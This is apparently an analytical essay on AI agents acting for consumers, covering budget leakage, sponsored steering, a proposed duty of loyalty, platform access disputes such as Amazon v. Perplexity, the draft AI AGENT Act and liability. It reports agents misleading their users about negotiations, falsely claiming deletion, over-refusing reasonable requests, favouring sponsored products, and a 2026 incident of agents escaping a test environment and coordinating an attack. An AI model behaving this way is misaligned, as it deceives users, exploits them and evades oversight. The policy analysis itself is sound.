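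An agent can also harm its user by representing her faithfully. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for wireless headphones in a short conversation with a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a description of the customer (for example, a consultant who travels a lot) but no budget. In the other half, it had a budget and instructions to keep it secret. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay, which ranged from $50 to $500.

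For every extra dollar a customer would pay, the estimate rose by $1.00 if the agent had a description of her, but by only $0.21 if it had a budget to keep secret. Deleting the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcripts hardly reduced the leak, because the agent's behaviour still revealed what she would pay. An agent acting for a student focuses on a $40 difference in price, while one acting for an audiophile asks about sound quality. The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular budget, so real users' descriptions probably reveal less. Still, a user who expects the seller to adjust the price may do better to give her agent a budget and ask for secrecy than to describe her life. Alavi and Nozari think that instructions cannot stop the leak, and suggest placing an intermediary between agent and seller to hide who the customer is, though this would make the service less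 personal.

### How the provider's interest gets in

Language models are expensive to run, and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) presents advertising as a natural way to help cover the cost. Commissions tie the provider's income even more closely to what the user buys, and a provider that is also a shop can favour its own goods. Stanford HAI gives the example of Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon introduced in May 2026. The agent draws on a user's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon gains if the user stays in its app and if the agent favours its advertisers, and it does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. Amazon therefore has a motive to bias the agent's recommendations, but this does not show that it does so.

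Data collection strengthens the other incentives. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) notes that today's recommendation systems rely on statistical patterns across many people and have little effect on any one of them. An agent that handles someone's mail, calendar and purchases would know her as a close friend does, and could tailor its influence to her. She would also find it hard to switch agents, because a new one would have to learn everything again.

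The best evidence on how well such steering works comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. Some participants used a search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

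| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

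The harm in this experiment was small. Participants the chatbot had persuaded were as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and the share who kept it was only about 5 percentage points lower once they learned of the sponsorship. Steering harms users more when the sponsored product is more expensive or worse. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Some promoted payday loans when instructed to.

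### What disclosure can do

Disclosure is the mildest remedy and leaves the choice to the user. But in the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A label works best on a list, where the reader can skip the marked item. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, observes that an agent that condenses ten hotels into one sentence of advice leaves no room for a label. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes enclosing a sponsor's text in special markers before the model writes its answer, to show which words come from the sponsor. These markers cannot show that the agent left out a better product.

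If the agent buys without asking, no person reads the label, but the agent might. In the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label cut a product's chance of being selected from 10% to about 8 or 9%, even though the user had not asked the agent to avoid advertising. Requiring shops to label advertising in a form software can read may therefore help users whose agents are independent of the shop.

Users can also defend themselves. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a thirty-token request for a table (roughly twenty words) removed the preference for sponsored products in each of twelve models. It did not solve the problem of sponsored products that are themselves harmful. The method also works only as long as the provider tolerates it, since a provider could train its agent to fill in the table selectively.

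### A duty of loyalty and its price

Stanford HAI argues that the law should regulate the agent's conduct as well as require disclosure. It wants Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and providers, starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. They would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm those users. They could use the data they collect only for the user's task, unless the user consented to more, and would need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. The draft AI AGENT Act would similarly ban benefiting the provider at the user's expense. Legislation is necessary because courts are unlikely to derive the duty from existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly.

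A duty deters only if breaking it costs more than it earns. Suppose an agent steers a user to a product that pays its provider a £6 commission but is worth £10 less to her than the best alternative. If 5% of such cases come to light, the penalty has to satisfy

0.05 × penalty ≥ £6

penalty ≥ £120

If the provider only had to compensate the user for her £10 loss, it would pay an average of 50p per steered sale and gain £5.50. If it also had to hand over the commission, it would still gain £5.20.

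A detection rate of 5% is realistic. When the chatbot in the book experiment hid its intent, participants scored 9.5% at identifying promoted products. If half of the users who noticed won a claim, the rate would be just under 5%. Few would sue over £10, so Stanford HAI does not want to rely on private lawsuits and proposes that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. Better detection also allows smaller penalties. If inspections uncovered half of all cases, a £12 penalty would be enough.

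### Telling disloyalty from error

Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts could identify a breach. They argue that, without internal records, a court could not tell whether a harmful output resulted from careless testing, a risk the company knowingly took or a deliberate trade-off. This is right for a single purchase, but a court could learn more from a pattern across many purchases. Suppose one supplier in five pays commission. If the agent's mistakes are honest, about 20 in every 100 bad recommendations should favour those suppliers, and the number will rarely exceed 28. If it is 60, chance is not a plausible explanation.

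An agent that favours suppliers who pay commission might still not be disloyal, because those suppliers may also buy the top row, which attracts agents anyway. To separate the two effects, a tester has to vary only the commission. Liu comes close to this by having a simulated traveller consider the same holiday twice, once after a message from a model told that it earns commission and once after a plain factual description. Across 143 pairs, the sales message led to a net 11 more acceptances, an increase of 7.7 percentage points. With a different model as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points.

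Liu chose holidays that the travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, so the effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller. Part of the effect may come from sales language in general. A regulator could isolate the commission's effect by comparing a sales message from a model that was told about the commission with one from a model that wasn't.

Under agency law, a human agent may not take a secret commission, whether or not it affected his advice. A court therefore needs to find only the payment, which should appear in the company's accounts. Applied to AI agents, this rule would also cover steering that nobody intended. For example, *Advertising in AI systems* suggests using people's reactions to advertisements as a training signal, and a model trained that way could learn to push products without being instructed to. But the rule would miss a shop that favours its own goods,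 because no commission is paid. Regulators would still have to look for patterns in such cases.

### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Stanford HAI would bind both the developer and the provider, but only when an agent they control acts for a user, and only within the task she delegated. Cheong and colleagues object that control is spread among the companies that train the model, host it, build a product around it and supply its tools. The user has no contract with most of these companies.

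It seems sensible to divide the duty according to what each company can see and change. The provider negotiates the commission and deals with the user, so it should answer for the steered purchase. The developer should answer for training the model to favour a particular retailer, because the provider cannot easily detect this. One precedent is the American Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which Cheong and colleagues cite. It places duties of loyalty and disclosure on advisory firms and coordinates their responsibilities with those of brokers and custodians.

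One provider may also have customers on both sides of a deal. Agency law allows a person to represent both sides only if each gives informed consent. A click on standard terms would hardly count, especially if the user's agent accepted them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker. A company can be an honest matchmaker for two users if both know its role. If it charges each side a flat fee, it has little reason to favour either, but a percentage of the price gives it a reason to favour the seller.

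### Whether agents are ready for the role

Cheong and colleagues object more fundamentally that today's AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of a human agent. Besides loyalty, these include keeping the principal informed, taking care and obeying lawful instructions. In one case they cite, an agent handed over 124 emails with sensitive personal data after somebody other than its owner called the request urgent. In another, an agent told a researcher it had deleted certain names when it could still access them. Software also doesn't fear losing money and reputation, as a human broker does.

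The Stanford proposal places the duty on companies, so it does not depend on agents fearing penalties. A £120 penalty matters a good deal to a provider that could incur it with each of a million customers. Cheong and colleagues also favour statutes that spread responsibility among companies, so the two sides are closer than they appear. The remaining dispute is whether companies can build agents that behave as the duty requires.

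In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in situations such as one where a woman asks $15,000 for her used car, wants her agent to keep secret that she would accept $12,000, and a buyer presses the agent to reveal it. Nine models failed their user in fewer than 20% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused users' reasonable requests, such as to summarize their own notes. Every method the researchers tried for reducing either leaks or refusals increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills, so independent replication would be useful.

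Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, are more optimistic. They trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to infer the user's secrets, and scored each answer by

reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

with both quantities between 0 and 1. Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in the larger of these models, and usefulness rose by up to 11 points. Small models, at least, can improve on both measures at once. Larger ones need it too, since GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget during a negotiation. The formula also contains a judgement about what users want. An agent that completes the task and reveals everything scores 0.5, while one that reveals nothing and achieves nothing scores 0. A user whose secret matters more than the deal would rank them the other way round.

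These tests cover pressure from outsiders. Providers have good commercial reasons to train their agents to resist that pressure, but no comparable reason to train them not to favor options that earn the provider a commission. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent will avoid self-dealing.

Involving the user more closely helps only in part. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, such as the sale of a bicycle. In half, a simulated user advised one of the agents and had to approve the deal. In the rest, the agents had only written instructions. Agents with a user present obtained 13.7% more on average. But they misled that user in 14.3% of negotiations, for example by claiming that a seller would not lower the price when the seller had said no such thing. The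 rate ranged from 1.6% to 50% across models.

The user's advice produced the better deals. When the simulated user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. Agents still misled the user in 8.6% of these games. Misleading the user did not improve the result, so it looks more like error than strategy. It still undermines approval as a safeguard, because a user may approve a deal that her agent has described wrongly. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should therefore show her the actual terms, as the trusted screen in Google's payment protocol does.

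### Agents with no other master

Kapoor and colleagues would rather remove the conflict of interest than police it. They contrast platform agents, which companies control and design in their own interests, with "agent advocates" that act only for the user. An advocate could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform would see the user's data. Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, for open technical standards, and for rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

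An agent from a new company is not necessarily independent. Kapoor and colleagues note that some younger AI companies, including OpenAI, want to become platforms themselves. An advocate built on another company's model may also inherit preferences from that model's training. Even an independent agent can misunderstand what its user wants or choose an option because it is listed first.

Somebody also has to pay for an agent that refuses commissions. Suppose a provider could earn the £6 commission on 20 of a user's purchases a year. Refusing it loses the provider £120 and saves the user £200, so she would still be £80 better off if she paid £120 more for a subscription than for a free agent. But she cannot see whether the provider takes commissions as well. If half of the paid agents secretly do, the subscription saves her only £100 on average, which is less than the extra £120 she pays. Honest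 providers would then lose customers because of the dishonest ones. Paid agents therefore need the duty of loyalty, or credible testing, to make their promise to refuse commissions believable.

Many people could not afford £120. A government could offer them a free public agent, which would earn no commissions but might still have a conflict of interest, because the government that runs it would pay for every benefit it helped people to claim. Legal aid faces the same conflict, and deals with it by having the state pay for lawyers who owe their loyalty to the client.

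## Deciding which services must admit people's agents

An agent with a clear mandate and no conflict of interest is of little use if the services it needs refuse to deal with it. A refusal matters less if the user can go elsewhere. Suppose ten energy suppliers would save the household $15, $30 and so on up to $150 a year. If five of them, picked at random, block the agent, the best saving it can find is still $137.50 on average. If eight block it, the average falls to $110. But the agent may also need last year's meter readings, which only the current supplier has. If that supplier refuses to provide them, the agent cannot compare offers. The supplier has a good reason to refuse, because the agent would use the data to help the customer switch.

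Many errands require an agent to use several services. If a task needs all four of a set of services, and each independently has a 90% chance of admitting the agent, the agent can finish only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The case for requiring a service to admit agents is therefore strongest where the user has no substitute for it.

### How services keep agents out

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways websites used to control visiting programs. They published a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that programs should not visit, and they looked for signs of automation, such as requests faster than a person could make. Obeying the file is voluntary, and some AI companies' programs ignored it. Newer agents operate an ordinary browser in which the user has already logged in, so their activity looks like the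 user's own. Sites have responded with stronger tests that a visitor is human, and developers keep finding ways around them. Because platforms often block agents secretly, a user may not know whether her agent was blocked or failed for another reason.

Platforms also use their terms of service to restrict automated access. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times all do this, and the head of product at X threatened to ban anyone who experimented with automation. Such terms bind the user, who risks losing an account that may hold years of purchases or contacts.

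The third method is to sue. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. The older law of trespass to property helps platforms less. In 2000 eBay used it to stop a program that generated about 1.5% of its daily traffic, but in 2003 California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel because the defendant had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers. Courts have held that collecting pages anyone can see without logging in does not break the anti-hacking law, but these rulings do little for shopping agents, which usually need the user's account.

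### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). It comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where Amazon and many other large platforms are based.

Perplexity, an AI company, released a browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on her computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not admit the company's AI products, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send websites a line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise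 and block the Assistant. Amazon, which had launched its own AI agents that year, sued Perplexity in November 2025.

On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, though she had earlier called the question close. She found the Assistant's access unauthorised because Amazon had not permitted it, even though users had (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law*, 2026). She had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through consenting users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon met the $5,000 requirement partly by counting the hours its employees had spent on tools to block Comet. If those hours count, almost any large platform that tries hard to keep an agent out will meet the requirement.

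The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, then cancelled it on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read as a person or a company. In its view the Assistant is a tool, so someone else must have done the accessing. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, but the user's browser does, so the court concluded that on these facts the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

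Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The refusal left the August ruling in place and sent the dispute back to the district court.

The ruling leaves open whether an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. The judges decided who had accessed Amazon, so they did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal made that access unauthorised. In *Power Ventures*, the same court had assumed access and analysed authorisation. An agent that runs in its provider's data centre and contacts Amazon from there might therefore still fall under the older case. It seems odd for so much to depend on where the software runs, which has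 little to do with whether it harms the shop.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may give developers "a measure of protection". Users gained less, because although Perplexity has avoided an injunction under the CFAA and California's computer-access law, nobody has ordered Amazon to let the Assistant in. Amazon can still try to block it, and if the user is the one accessing the store, Amazon can enforce its terms against her by closing her account.

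### The argument for a right of access

Pattison and colleagues want new legislation rather than further stretching old laws, and they base their case on three principles. The first, *delegation*, is that a user who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent she has authorised. The agent, like a browser, has no separate claim to access. Pattison and colleagues distinguish this from sharing an account with another person, which platforms often forbid. The other person gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an agent that reads an article for its user would not have bought its own subscription.

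That reply is right about the agent but leaves out its provider, which may earn money from each visit and compete with the platform, as Perplexity does with Amazon. It also depends on a user's entitlement staying the same when software exercises it. A restaurant that takes bookings without a deposit relies on few people bothering to reserve tables at twelve places and choose on the night. An agent could do this easily. Pattison and colleagues would hold agents to the same limits as their users, but the only limit on users here is the effort of making twelve bookings. Services that admit agents will have to write rules for behavior that this effort used to limit.

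The second principle is *transparency*. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and their principals, for example with the credentials described earlier. However, where a person could visit anonymously, an agent need only show that somebody has authorised it.

Perplexity's refusal to label its agent shows the problem with only requiring agents to identify themselves. If platforms may block whomever they like, they can shut out agents that identify themselves while unknowingly admitting those that pose as humans. A duty to identify is fair only if agents that comply get some protection against being blocked.

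The third principle, *proportional restriction*, provides that protection. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete risk for which it has evidence from incidents or safety tests. The restriction must reduce that risk and must not do more harm than good, and it would be allowed only if no milder measure would work as well. A platform could not restrict agents to protect its competitive position or to make it hard for users to leave.

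Platforms object that they own their servers and may choose whom to serve. American competition law largely supports them, since the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept this, so they look to legislatures. They think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already act against platforms that secretly degrade agents' access, because the secrecy may deceive paying customers. But a platform could comply by announcing that it blocks all agents.

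### Do the platforms' reasons justify a ban?

Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5% of a shop's visitors switched to such agents, its traffic would nearly double:

0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95

That is a real cost, but the shop can take milder measures than a ban. A shop that spends a tenth of a cent serving a human visitor would spend 2 cents serving an agent, and it can charge for this or limit the number of requests. Much of the traffic that platforms complain about also comes from programs other than people's agents. According to data from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025. Under the three principles, platforms could keep blocking those programs.

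Fraud is a poor reason for banning agents that identify themselves, because a thief with a stolen password will not disclose that he is using an agent. But agents make fraud harder to detect. Platforms look for behaviour unlike a normal customer's, such as unnatural mouse movements, and this works less well when honest customers use agents too. A shop could reasonably turn away agents without credentials, and ask the user to confirm before an agent sends an expensive order to a new address.

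The security worry became more vivid in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. These agents were not acting for customers, so a rule about admitting customers' agents would have made no difference. But the incident shows what agents can do once inside a system, and someone who hijacks a customer's agent by prompt injection starts with valid access. That risk justifies giving agents narrow permissions that can be revoked quickly. It would justify a complete ban on agents only for functions where a single failure could be disastrous.

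Lost advertising revenue is harder to dismiss as a reason for blocking agents. Pattison and colleagues argue that it may be illegitimate, since the law allows people to use ad blockers and an agent that ignores advertisements does much the same. But websites may also turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and some do. So the comparison doesn't show that sites must serve users whose agents ignore advertisements.

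A better answer is that sites can charge for access instead. People rarely want to decide whether an article is worth 2 cents, but an agent could decide for them, which might make very small payments practical. Until such payments are common, the case for compulsory access is weaker for a small publisher that depends on advertising than for a large shop that also earns money when an agent buys something. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms impose restrictions based on cost, which could help publishers in the meantime.

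The privacy of other users limits the delegation principle. A user who may read her friends' messages is not necessarily entitled to send them to a company, but an agent that works from screenshots may do so. Facebook once let apps collect data about the friends of people who installed them. Facebook estimated that one app with about 270,000 users exposed the data of up to 87 million people to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A ban on agents would prevent such misuse, but so would a rule that an agent's provider may use friends' messages only for the user's task and must then delete them. The platform cannot check what happens on the provider's servers, so this rule works only if a regulator enforces it.

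An agent's presence can itself be harmful in places that exist for people to deal with one another. Pattison and colleagues accept that a support group may exclude agents. They also defend Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing and creating articles in March 2026. It was fairly well behaved and admitted to being an AI, but hundreds of similar agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new text.

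### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed a law that resembles the three principles. He released a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced bill has the same four main parts as the draft: a right to delegate, a duty on platforms to provide access, duties for agents, and registration with the FTC. The draft, published by Warner's office as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), explains how each part would work.

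Under the draft, users could appoint an agent to handle their purchases, posts and account settings on a large platform, on the same terms as if they did it themselves. The draft defines a large platform as a service that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. That threshold spares small companies the cost of building an interface, but size is an imperfect guide to whether users have an alternative. The household's energy supplier might have 2 million customers and be the only source of their meter readings, yet it would not have to admit their agents.

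Platforms must offer access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and give rival agents an interface equivalent to the one their own agents use. They may charge for heavy use, but the fee must be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Lost advertising revenue probably doesn't count as a cost. If a platform earns $10 a year from showing a customer sponsored products and spends 50 cents a year serving her agent, it could charge the agent's provider about 50 cents. It would have to recover any lost advertising revenue from sellers or from all of its customers.

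**Refusals.** A platform may refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent. It may also set security standards, which it must file with the FTC for publication. If it refuses an agent under these standards, it must report the reason to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal, and the FTC can order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported. But the platform may keep the agent out while the provider fixes the problem, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding appeals, so a start-up could run out of money while waiting.

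**Duties of agents.** Besides the ban on self-dealing, agents must protect users' data, follow their instructions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care and keep real-time records. They may not use data for advertising or pass their authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent. Users cannot waive any of this. The data rules cover information about any identifiable person if the agent accesses it on the user's behalf, so they would also protect the user's friends.

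Under the draft, providers must register before their agents use the interfaces. The FTC may accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate it. A dishonest provider could therefore have access to accounts for up to six months before anyone checks. The draft also counts a person who runs her own agent as a provider, so somebody who installs an independent agent on her laptop to avoid the big companies would apparently have to register with a federal agency.

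**Certification.** An agent certified by a recognised independent body is presumed to comply unless the FTC shows otherwise. No single provider or platform may own the body or supply most of its revenue. But the body could still earn all of its income from the providers it certifies, and it would lose business by being strict. TRUSTe's privacy seals failed under similar conditions.

**Standards and penalties.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open protocols for delegation, identification, revocation and records, or to develop them where none exist. Platforms would have to document their interfaces within 120 days, so some might build interfaces that the standards then make obsolete. In setting fines, the FTC counts each affected user as a separate violation. Since the maximum for knowingly breaking an FTC rule exceeds $50,000 per violation,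 a breach affecting 1,000 people could in principle lead to a fine of more than $50 million.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the technical prerequisites for the June draft are not yet in place. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority. The firm also says that compulsory interfaces could give attackers more ways into a platform, and that sellers will try to influence the agents that use them.

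The bill is written for agents that enter through a special interface. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, it does not address agents that operate the user's browser as if they were the user, which is also a gap, and one that matters more after the *Perplexity* ruling. Providers that use the interface take on duties, must keep records and may be fined. A provider whose agent uses the browser without identifying itself avoids most of this in practice, and in the western states it now has a precedent in its favour. The bill would work better if it also required agents that use a browser to identify themselves, and protected those that did from unjustified blocking.

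The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists Warner as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It has not become law. Unless it passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

### The European route

The European Union has no equivalent bill, but its laws already require some companies to open their systems. Under the Digital Markets Act, users of "gatekeepers", very large platforms such as Amazon's marketplace, can authorise another company to receive their data continuously and free of charge. An agent could use this right to read a user's order history, but not to place an order.

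Banking law goes further. Since 2018 the second Payment Services Directive has required banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account and start payments from it with her consent. A bank may refuse only for objective, documented reasons relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. Warner's draft has a similar procedure.

| | AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Digital Markets Act | Payment Services Directive |
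|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give access | Services with over 50 million American customers | Designated gatekeepers, usually with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | All banks with online payment accounts |
| What a user's delegate may do | Almost anything the user can do | Receive her data | Read accounts and start payments |
| Who may be a delegate | Providers registered with the FTC | Anyone the user authorises | Companies that a financial regulator has authorised or registered |

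The banking rules apply to small banks as well as large ones. This fits the problem better than a size threshold, because a customer whose money is at a small bank needs access to that bank. But the rules cover a narrow set of actions that are much the same at every bank, and the companies relying on the rules need a regulator's approval. Writing equivalent rules for every shop and social network would be far harder.

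European competition law is also less favourable to platforms than *Trinko*. In *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025), Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using apps in cars, work with another company's app for finding charging stations. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal may be an abuse of a dominant position if the company built the platform for others to use, even if rivals could survive without it. The company can defend itself by showing that access would threaten the platform's security. An agent provider could try to use this ruling against a dominant shop, but it would have to show that the shop had opened its systems to outside software. Cases like this also take years. The dispute over the charging app began in 2018, and an agent provider's product would probably have changed a great deal by the time it won.

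Consumer law offers a different argument. Under a 1993 European directive, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer, and a blanket ban on agents might count as unfair. If it did, the shop could no longer rely on the ban to close her account. But it could keep its technical blocks, so consumer law alone would leave her in roughly the same position as Comet's users after the *Perplexity* ruling.

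### Public services

The argument for admitting agents is strongest for public services. A citizen whose agent is blocked cannot take her tax return to another tax office, whereas Pattison and colleagues' argument that disclosure lets users punish platforms for blocking agents relies on users being able to go elsewhere. Citizens also have a legal right to many public services, and the people who find the forms hardest are often those who most need the help. Yet Warner's draft covers consumer-facing communications, retail and information services, and the Digital Markets Act covers commercial platforms, so neither was written for services such as a benefits office. British ministers have not set out a policy either, as Loosemore complained.

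Public offices have long experience with human representatives. The American tax authority has separate rules for who can see a taxpayer's information and who can represent her. She can use Form 8821 to let any person or organisation receive her tax information, but the representative she appoints with Form 2848 must be an individual eligible to practise before the authority, such as a lawyer or accountant. An office could admit AI agents in similar stages. They might first read deadlines and check what their user is entitled to, then fill in forms for her to submit, and only later file routine requests on their own. Mistakes at the last stage can be serious, because a false statement on a benefit claim may expose the user to a penalty even if she never saw it.

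The reasons for restricting agents also carry different weight in a public office, which has no advertising revenue to lose. Charging for access would cover the cost of extra traffic, but the charge would fall on people who claim benefits because they are poor. The most difficult problem is the number of claims. Suppose 150,000 people qualify for a benefit, but only 100,000 claim it because the form is long, and each claim costs $50 to process. If agents lead everyone who qualifies to apply, along with 50,000 people who don't qualify, processing costs rise from $5 million to $10 million.

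Half of that increase comes from people claiming what the legislature meant them to have, so it cannot be a reason to keep agents out. The office may try to reduce the other half, for example by publishing the eligibility rules in a form that agents can check before they file. But valid claims also cost the government the benefit itself, which is usually far more than $50. An office under pressure to save money would gain from blocking agents and could blame the invalid claims. So it should have to give reasons for refusing an agent, as platforms would under Warner's draft, and the citizen should be able to appeal to someone outside the office.

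## Deciding who pays when an agent causes harm

An agent can do damage its user never asked for, even after services have admitted it. Suppose the household from the energy example goes away for a week in January and tells its agent to keep the bill down. The agent turns the heating off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $20,000 of damage to the flat below. The rules on authority determine whether a supplier can hold the household to a deal, but they don't help the neighbour, who never dealt with the agent.

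A liability rule compensates the victim and gives whoever has to pay a reason to prevent similar harm. Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. With AI agents, that party is often not the person who gave the instruction, and may be unable to pay.

### Who could have prevented the flood

The household could have checked the weather forecast and the agent's plan. But suppose such floods happen to one household in 50,000 each year and cause $20,000 of damage each. The expected annual damage is then 40 cents per household, so it is reasonable not to spend ten minutes, worth $5, on checking. A provider with a million customers faces 20 such floods a year, or $400,000 of damage. If it can prevent them by spending $200,000 a year on a rule that keeps every home above a minimum temperature, it should.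 But it has little reason to do so if only households are liable, because few customers consider the risk to their downstairs neighbors when choosing an agent.

The household knows some things the provider doesn't, such as whether a pipe runs along an outside wall. If the agent had warned about frost and the household had overridden it, the household should pay most of the bill.

The developer can correct a model's tendency to pursue one number and ignore everything else, and can do so for every provider that uses the model, but it knows nothing about this building. The platform here is the heating manufacturer's online service, which accepted the command. It could refuse all commands to set the temperature below 8°C, which would also protect against careless humans. The agent was in the best position to leave the heating on, but it has no money to pay for the damage and nothing else that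 a penalty could take away.

### What the neighbour has to prove

Even if the defendant could have prevented the harm and can afford to pay, the victim still has to prove the case. How hard that is depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | What the neighbour must prove | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the flood | The defendant holds most of the evidence |
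| Vicarious liability | Somebody working for the defendant committed a wrong in the course of that work | Software owes no legal duties, so strictly it cannot commit a wrong |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage | A defect in a model is hard to demonstrate, and purely financial losses are usually excluded |
| Strict liability | The defendant's agent caused the damage | The defendant also pays for harm it could not have prevented |

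Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. The provider fails this test because the precaution would have cost $200,000 and would have been expected to prevent $400,000 of harm. But the neighbour can show this only with the provider's own incident statistics, and an expert who could interpret them might charge more than the $20,000 at stake.

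Under strict liability, the neighbour would not need the statistics. The provider would do the calculation itself and install the rule to save money. It would still pay for floods that no sensible precaution could stop, and would pass that cost on to its customers. The advantage is that the agent's price would then include the damage it does.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for its employees' wrongs even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The rule does not directly cover AI agents, though the comparison with employees seems natural and regulators have used it. It requires an employee who did something wrong, and the law cannot find a program at fault. A legislature that wanted the rule to cover agents could ask whether the conduct would have been wrongful in a human employee.

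### Harm that nobody foresaw

Hadfield and Koh raise a problem for all of these rules. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Even strict product liability now has exceptions for unforeseeable consumer behaviour and outside causes, and agency law limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Instructions to agents are also becoming more general ("go make $1 million"), and it is unclear whether users will have any reliable way to limit what an agent does in response. Hadfield and Koh conclude that lawmakers will probably have to write new rules.

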